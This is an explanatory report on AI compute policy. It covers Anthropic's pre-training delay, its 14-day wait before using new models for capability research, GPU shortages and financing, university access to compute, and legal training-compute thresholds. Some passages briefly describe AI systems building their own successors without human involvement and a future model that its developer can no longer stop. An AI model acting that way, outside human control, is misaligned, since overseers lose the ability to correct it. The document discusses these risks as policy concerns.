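Anthropic announced its own restrictions on November 30, 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely.

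Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. No safety incident prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said the company would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. Smaller in-house research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

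Pre-training a frontier model uses so many chips that even a short delay frees a lot of compute. If Anthropic had planned to use 100,000 H100s, a six-week delay would free about 100 million GPU-hours, worth $150 million to $300 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. That is one and a half times the compute needed for the training run in the earlier example. Anthropic hasn't said how it is using the chips instead, but given its unmet demand, they are very unlikely to be idle.

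The finished model may also be less than six weeks late. Anthropic expected the last of its SpaceX capacity to arrive in December, so it could have more chips in January than it had in November. For example, a run that would take 90 days on 100,000 GPUs would take 60 days on 150,000 if it scaled perfectly. Starting it 42 days late on the larger cluster would delay the finished model by 12 days.

Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than changing how it uses its chips. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A GPU can start a different job within minutes, but an engineer securing model weights can't also design the next model. However, AI agents, which Anthropic's researchers already use heavily, could do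 some of the engineer's old work.

Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei described "costly delays". Holding back a release doesn't necessarily reduce research, because serving customers of a popular new model takes up GPUs that research could use. Anthropic's existing products remain on sale. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models as recently as November 9.

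Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had delayed pre-training "for more than a month". Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

### The 14-day wait

Under Anthropic's other measure, the company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. During the wait, staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety research once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

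This rule doesn't take GPUs away from capability researchers. A researcher who wants AI to write training code can keep using the previous Claude model, and total compute use will probably stay about the same. The loss to research is the difference in usefulness between the old and new models over two weeks, which could be small for routine code but much larger for any experiments that only the new model can do. The exemption gives staff a reason to use the new model for safety work first, but Anthropic decides which work qualifies, and some work, such as improving a model's honesty, can make the model both safer and better at research.

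Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend the wait. How much this would slow research depends on how often labs train such models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its new Fable and Mythos models 48 days later. If a lab finished a significantly better model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would leave researchers one version behind for less than a third of the time. Under a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one version behind, and two behind for 12 days of each cycle. Anthropic's recent releases might not all be big enough improvements to require the longer wait.

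Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six Claude generations away from being unable to stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

Häggström's 84 days assumes that research makes no progress during the waits, which he calls optimistic. That assumption is unrealistic because researchers would carry on with older models, so the real delay would be shorter. The number of generations in his calculation is a guess, but his criticism of the length doesn't depend on it. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Amodei would presumably reply that a safety-minded company loses its influence if it falls behind. Häggström thinks that a company on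 course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

Someone also needs to check that a lab is keeping to a voluntary wait. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which might let them see what researchers use a new model for. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

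### Steering compute towards safer uses

Policymakers could accept that compute will move and try to influence where it goes. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed this after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the word "pacing" vague and suggested a more specific policy.

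Policymakers would first identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm, such as cyber or biological attacks, and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move compute and staff to other work. They could run existing models for more people and build new applications like AlphaFold, or work on making further automation safer, through both research on the models and defences outside the lab.

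The policy is attractive because society would still benefit from the chips, and companies would have less reason to resist than if they had to leave expensive hardware idle. Fist and colleagues expect that AI might still improve much faster under their policy than it does today, which will disappoint anyone who, like Häggström, wants the leading labs to stop.

In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially because governments might regulate badly. They leave open which research the thresholds should cover, what the best alternative use of the compute would be, and whether the US government should try to influence that choice. For now they recommend preparation, including more disclosure by companies and better ways to verify what AI hardware is doing. They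 chose measures that should be cheap or useful even if the danger never arises.

Part of their doubt concerns how much automation has sped up progress. When they wrote in August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. According to WSOC-TV, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase was due to AI assistance. The estimate covers only one company, but it strengthens the case for preparing thresholds soon.

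OpenAI's figures suggest that the thresholds would have to cover more than one model. After the Astra limits, most of the compute went to the most similar work still permitted, reinforcement learning on other models, and the figures don't show a clear shift towards safety research or wider use of AI. A threshold for a type of research, applied to every model capable of it, would leave researchers fewer close alternatives. But it would also restrict more harmless work, and Fist and colleagues want to restrict only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

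The incentives would need to strongly favour safety research, because serving customers earns far more. If companies could choose freely, they would probably use most of the compute to serve customers. The revenue could then pay for more capability research once the restriction ended, as product sales do in the earlier two-year example.

Outsiders couldn't easily check whether a company had moved its GPUs, just as they can't easily check a lab's promises of compute for safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* raises the same difficulty about speed limits on AI research. Even if a company did move GPUs from its own research to its customers, it could end up supporting the restricted work, because some of those customers might use its models to automate AI research.

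## Who gets the chips: companies, universities and governments

Before a lab can divide its GPUs between teams, another company has to agree to supply them. In 2026 there weren't enough GPUs for everyone who could pay, so suppliers chose among their customers and set stricter terms. Universities can rarely meet those terms, so for large amounts of compute they mostly depend on public machines and credits that companies donate.

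### From the factory to the user

When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it decides whose orders to fill, and a few customers matter far more to it than the rest. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Google relies less on Nvidia because it designs its own TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity.

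The chips often go first to a company that assembles servers. The buyer then has to install the servers, which can take months. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, so its estimate of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents, is lower than its sales total.

Once the chips are running, their owner divides them between cloud customers, its own AI lab and its other products. It is unclear which use is largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In one analysis, Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, but its later estimate of DeepMind's compute equals about a third of the chips Google had bought. Some of the difference may be chips that Google hadn't installed yet.

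Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud provider. The next table shows its median estimates of who used the chips in December 2025.

| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
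|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | itself, partly with investors |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute in operation. Most of the rest ran other products and served other customers. Owners could move some of it to frontier labs if offered enough money, so a lab's current compute is a fairly poor guide to how much it could get in a year or two.

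Countries' shares are even more lopsided. The US has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI used customs records, which work well here because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its chips were on average about half as powerful as those elsewhere.

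Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had earlier estimated Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The estimate was based on sales and company disclosures, and left out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's share could fall again, since Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its H200 chips there, according to Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures*.

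### The shortage of 2026

The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Hindustan Times reprinted. A company with the same budget could therefore rent over a third fewer H100s. The H100 first shipped in 2022, and a chip of that age would normally be getting cheaper.

Other measures give different prices. In October 2026 one index of actual deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covered neoclouds, companies that specialise in buying AI chips and renting them out. Amazon, a much larger provider, charged $5.97 for H100s that customers reserved in blocks, up from $5.19 in August, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*. Terms and quality of service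 differ, so none of these is the single price of a GPU-hour. A customer who is turned away would probably pay more than any of them.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the largest customers have increased their spending faster. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and about that much every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices explain some of this growth, but two customers growing this quickly leave less computing power for the others.

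The shortage led companies to rent from critics and competitors. Elon Musk had publicly criticised Anthropic before it leased more than 300 megawatts of computing power from his company SpaceX in May. Afterwards he wrote that he was impressed with its senior staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". SpaceX also rents chips to Google, although Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Meta, which turned Anthropic down, has signed deals to rent from Google and from the neocloud CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Apart from Meta, owners with more chips than they can use well seem to care more about the rent than about who pays it.

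Start-ups had a harder time, and the contract terms hurt them at least as much as the price. They could once rent a cluster from Amazon without committing to it for years. Cloud providers have since moved to multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost due up front, and they sometimes want a guarantor who will pay if the start-up can't.

In 2025 a start-up backed by Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young businesses, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run but couldn't find a suitable contract. The table shows what such a start-up would pay for H100s at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, assuming a 30% deposit.

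| Contract | GPU-hours | Total cost | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 175,000 | $0.48 million | $0.14 million |
| One year | 1.05 million | $2.9 million | $0.86 million |
| Three years | 3.15 million | $8.6 million | $2.6 million |

The deposit on the one-year contract is nearly twice the full cost of the two months the start-up needs. The start-up could try to rent out the GPUs for the other ten months, but it would lose money if prices fell.

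Investors have begun securing chips for the start-ups they fund. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own start-ups in July. Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm, employs a team that tracks available GPUs and negotiates for the companies it funds. The head of that team tells cloud providers about possible investments before Radical has decided to make them, so that the chips will be available if it does. This helps the start-ups that investors choose but makes chips harder to get for the others, because the investors who turned them down may also have reserved the chips.

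Some of the promised supply never arrived. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said many projects had been announced and then cancelled, or built much smaller than planned. Arcee, a start-up that makes open models, had a partner committed to providing both money and computing capacity, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was delayed. Announcements of future gigawatts are therefore a poor guide to what anyone can rent this year. San Francisco Compute, which inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, sent its chief technology officer across rural America and Asia to look for chips, and one promising site turned out to be servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

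Some companies may be adding to the shortage by signing contracts for more capacity than they need because they don't trust future supply. Others resell chips after their own products sell badly. Instinct, a start-up with a popular AI assistant, raised $1 billion in one round and still has to guess how much capacity to reserve. Its chief executive has wondered whether to buy enough now for 100 million users, which could ruin the company if those users never come.

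Several firms want to offer GPU futures, contracts that let buyers fix a price in advance. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, the exchange operator CME had planned to start trading them on October 5 but was still awaiting regulatory approval. Futures would help start-ups plan their costs, though they may be hard to standardise because GPUs lose value quickly and differ from one another. Two investors told Newcomer they had declined to invest in companies in this business because the shortage might not last.

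### When the supplier is also a backer and a rival

The largest labs can get around the problem of deposits and guarantors through financing deals that small companies can't get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems without having the money to buy them. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the deal. That company buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the machines.

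Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders accepted lower interest in return for this protection. The largest protected group lent $24 billion at 5.75%, while the unprotected group wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth somewhat less than that, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

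Google provides similar support for the buildings. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for five data centres that Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can also take over the lease if Fluidstack fails to pay, and it received rights to buy shares in the developer in return for its support.

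Google designs chips that Anthropic uses, rents computing power to it, guarantees the rent on Anthropic's data centres and runs a competing lab, DeepMind. Google could favour DeepMind the next time chips are short. It could also learn from Anthropic's orders roughly how large the company's next model will be and when training will start. Neither would require Google to breach an existing contract, and it could favour DeepMind by offering Anthropic worse terms on the next one.

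Customers can buy OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's hardware. Microsoft runs the models it sells on computers that OpenAI may not control and so can't move to research, according to Epoch AI. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales as its own and didn't pay for the compute.

Analysts quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) worried that the concentration of compute in a few companies could determine how fast AI develops. The concern is most serious for new competitors, because a founder who wants to challenge Google's models may have to rent chips from Google or from another cloud provider with its own AI lab.

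Anthropic's suppliers have good reasons to treat it well. It buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which compete with one another, so a supplier that treated it badly could lose a customer worth tens of billions of dollars. Broadcom and Google would also lose money if Anthropic failed. The suppliers' backing also helped get capacity built. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and few lenders would have offered such good terms without others sharing the risk.

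Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing probably won't limit the frontier labs soon, provided that established companies are willing to share the risk. This doesn't help a start-up that has one supplier and no guarantor. The established companies choose which labs to support, and they have an obvious reason to choose labs that will buy a lot of their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could depend less on these companies by owning hardware, which both are reportedly interested in doing, but few other developers could afford it.

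### What a university can do with a few hundred GPUs

Russell Wald, who runs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Marketplace in 2025 that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs in the table above, had about 2,000 times the computing capacity of such a university. The next table lists estimated times for some well-known training runs on 300 H100s, at the 40% utilisation used in the earlier example.

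| Training run | Operations | Time on 300 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | under 10 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.6 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 133 years |

Repeating GPT-4's training on a university's GPUs would take longer than many doctorates, and nobody else at the university could use the GPUs in the meantime. A university can still train specialised scientific models, and it can study and modify large models that companies have released for download.

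A research group with a few hundred GPUs can't train a large model several times, changing one thing each time. Comparing such models is often the cleanest way to find out what causes a behaviour. For example, researchers may want to know whether removing certain biology texts from the training data stops a model from giving instructions for a bioweapon. They can't test this on a finished commercial model because they can't change its training data, and the developer may not even tell them what was in it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its own models from scratch to study how to prevent such answers. Researchers with a few hundred GPUs can run such experiments on small models, but they can't be sure the results hold for the larger models people use.

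Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, also worries about results that companies would rather not publish. She compares AI developers to tobacco companies, which had reasons to keep quiet about lung cancer. Nobody outside the labs can tell how often companies withhold results. When only a handful of companies can run an experiment, they also decide whether to publish what they find. EleutherAI relies partly on donated cloud services, so even research meant to be independent of industry may need industry's help.

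Industry's share of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as quoted by Human Progress. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips and cost $200 billion. No university could match that. A shared machine would be more realistic, and it could be useful without matching those of the largest labs. With 10,000 H100s, it could complete the GPT-4 training run in the table in about two months.

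### Public machines and donated credits

The US government's main attempt to share computing power is the National AI Research Resource, the pilot programme that Heim, Anderljung and Belfield cited as an example of allocation. The National Science Foundation leads the programme, and researchers apply for access to government GPUs and other resources. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist who works with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that most federal supercomputers aren't well suited to the latest AI work. She thinks the government has to build new machines and probably subsidise commercial providers. She also wants access to extend beyond a few universities and nonprofits, which would leave less for each project unless the budget grew.

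When Marketplace described CalCompute, California had launched an initiative to look into building a public computing cluster for start-ups and nonprofit researchers, but had not yet built one. New York also had a public computing pilot.

In October 2026, more than 14 universities in ten southeastern and neighbouring states launched a consortium to build and share large computing facilities, according to The Vanguard USA. Universities, companies and the state of Georgia announced $1 billion for scientific computing and related training. An unspecified part of that money is for people, so the total can't be converted into a number of GPUs.

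The largest donation came at the same event, where eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and science tools to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Six other companies pledged the remaining $400 million. The White House didn't say how long the companies have to deliver, how the credits were valued or how the agencies will divide them.

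The missing method of valuation makes a big difference. If all $2.4 billion were credits for H100 time, which it isn't, the amount of computing would depend on the price the companies used:

| Price per GPU-hour | H100s for one year |
|---|---|
| $2.74 (index of actual deals) | 100,000 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price) | 78,000 |
| $5.97 (Amazon's reserved blocks) | 46,000 |

If the companies spread the credits over five years, scientists would have a fifth of these numbers at any one time.

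Credits for using a finished AI model are harder still to value. If Anthropic values its $150 million in credits at customer prices, and still takes in about $6.80 for each dollar it spends on serving customers, the credits might cost it about $22 million to provide. If we count the sales it gives up while it is short of chips, the cost could be the full $150 million. Both figures are defensible, so the cost to the company could be anywhere between them.

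Even at face value, $2.4 billion is about what Anthropic spent on compute every 22 days in the third quarter of 2026. It would still be a very large amount for academic science. At the lowest price in the table, the credits would pay for a year's use of more than 300 times as many H100s as the university in the earlier example has.

The companies decided how much to give and in what form. The credits are meant for the more than 15 federal agencies working on the programme's chosen problems in areas such as energy, health and space. The government made a separate $5 billion commitment to this work in July. A materials scientist has a good chance of benefiting, but someone who wants to study the faults of the donors' models may have to find computing power elsewhere. Credits can also tie a research group to a supplier, because moving software from one company's chips to another's takes work,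 and the group has to start paying when the credits run out. A public machine avoids both problems if its managers choose projects on merit, but the government has to fund it and keep replacing the chips.

### OpenAI's call for a government supply

OpenAI has asked the US government to secure computing power for government use. In a May 2026 letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He argued that the government has to secure future capacity now because new models arrive every few months, while new computing capacity takes much longer. He didn't propose an amount, a budget or a body to decide who could use the supply.

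Lehane's example was the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work once the model was available. He called this an exception and said the government had underinvested in similar machines. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI.

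The letter presents this as a national security issue, but OpenAI also sells models that such a reserve would run. Congress could reduce OpenAI's advantage by requiring the machines to support models from several developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve" with a very different purpose, which is to let officials control how fast AI develops. OpenAI's version would add a customer to a market that is already short of chips, and in the next year or two it could take capacity from the universities and start-ups with the weakest contracts.

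Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government stores in case of a disruption. He admits there are differences. Oil bought in 2026 will still burn in 2036, but GPUs bought in 2026 will probably be far behind the newest ones by then, and they do no useful work while they sit idle. Lehane wants a supply that the government can refresh, which would be expensive because it means buying new chips every few years whether or not there has been an emergency. The government could lend the machines to university researchers in quiet periods and take them back in a crisis, although the security rules at a place like Los Alamos would keep many of those researchers out.

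## Training-compute thresholds in law and their proposed replacements

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU has set one at 10^25 operations, and California and New York have set theirs at 10^26. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the two states'. These thresholds are easy to write into a law, but they become outdated quickly because developers keep learning to build equally good models with less compute. Critics would rather regulate large AI companies as a whole, or test what each model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text.

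### The argument for counting operations

The case for a threshold has three premises. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The third premise is that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training ends, because it has to reserve the chips and choose the amount of data in advance. If these are roughly true, a regulator can use compute to identify the few models that deserve scrutiny before anyone has used them, and leave other developers alone.

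Other simple measures have defects. A parameter count leaves out how much data the model learned from. The cost of a training run depends on chip prices, and test scores are available only once there is a model to test.

A model above the threshold may be safe, and how much that matters depends on what the law requires. Including some safe models does little harm if developers only have to submit a form, but a ban on training would need a much better measure of danger than training compute.

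### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list three signs of such a model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025): it took at least 10^23 operations to train, it can generate language, images or video, and it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model trained with less compute may still qualify if it is general enough, and one trained with more probably won't if it has a single defined task, such as forecasting the weather.

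The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

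The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

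President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered companies that hosted clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second, according to Ansari. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, so a company near the limit would have needed to know which precision counted. The US has had no federal compute threshold of this kind since the government revoked the order in January 2025.

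California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The law's text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

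A frontier developer has much heavier duties if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

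New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's bill text has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator and help pay for its work on AI. Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation.

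| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | over 10^25 | none | in force |
| US executive order of 2023 | over 10^26 | none | revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 | over $500 million, for the heavier duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 | over $500 million, for the heavier duties | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

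### Which operations count

Both state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular purpose. The EU's total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to one of the EU Act's recitals, which explain how to read the Act.

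Counting all training stages together prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. It also means that a model can cross the threshold late in development. For example, a developer might pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then use another 2 × 10^25 on more reinforcement learning than it had planned. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make the model a frontier model under California law after the developer thought the main work was over.

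The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count as well as to predict. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes the usual six. If the developer generates four tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 14 operations per parameter for each trained token, instead of six. Neither state's definition specifies whether to include generation, so two honest developers could report figures that differ by more than a factor of two.

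It is also unclear whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's model. If the original developer used more than 10^26 operations, the combined total exceeds the threshold however little compute the company adds. On a literal reading, a start-up that spent $5,000 adapting the model might qualify. A regulator would probably reject that reading, but the start-up would want to know before it began fine-tuning.

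### How better algorithms erode the number

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or an efficiency gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. People often round the central estimate to threefold a year. The next table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

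| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |

At the middle rate, two years after a model is trained with just over California's threshold, a developer could train one about as capable with a ninth of the compute. California's law would not cover the new model. The new model would still be just above the EU's threshold, but an equally capable one trained a little later would fall below it.

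Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023, so their range is a little old. It also averages over many kinds of improvement, some of which help only in very large training runs, so a small developer may benefit less than the table suggests.

Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that takes it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while models as dangerous as the ones it was written for can fall below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

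Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it regularly. This would exempt GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, which few people still think of as dangerous. But if training efficiency triples each year, it would also exempt a 2026 model trained with Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would match a 2024 model that needed 3.4 × 10^26.

The EU can change its threshold more easily, because the Commission can do so by itself and is supposed to when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) called 10^25 an initial threshold, but the number was unchanged in the July 2026 version of the law.

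An early version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust which developers were covered. Legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and told the state's technology department to recommend changes each year instead. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Any change will need a new law, so California's threshold may well stay the same while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

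### GPT-5, a stronger model from less compute

GPT-5 complicates ranking models by training compute because it reasons better than GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less compute in training.

OpenAI had practical reasons to train a smaller model. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, and another increase of that size would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, so it would have had to take close to half of them away from customers and experiments for about three months.

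OpenAI had also found that training a model to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning, gave large gains for relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that this couldn't last, because compute for this kind of training had grown so fast that tripling it would soon roughly triple total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

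How much this weakens a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and days used for GPT-4.5, combined with the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, give between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations. That whole range is well above the EU threshold. California's threshold falls within it, so GPT-4.5 might count as a frontier model there while GPT-5, the better model, does not.

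If GPT-5 did fall below the threshold, OpenAI would still be a large frontier developer because of its other models, so it would have to publish its risk framework. But it wouldn't have to apply the framework to GPT-5, publish a transparency report on it or report incidents involving it. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require incident reports for smaller models.

GPT-5 may be an exception. The measurements OpenAI published in November show much better pre-training in 2026. This fits Epoch AI's forecast of larger runs, although better algorithms could have produced the same improvement. A legislator could probably accept a rule that misjudges one generation of models, but a threshold so high that the best model in the world might fall below it would be harder to defend.

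### Inference and borrowed abilities

A developer can also get better results from a model after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* points out that no existing threshold accounts for this. For illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts.

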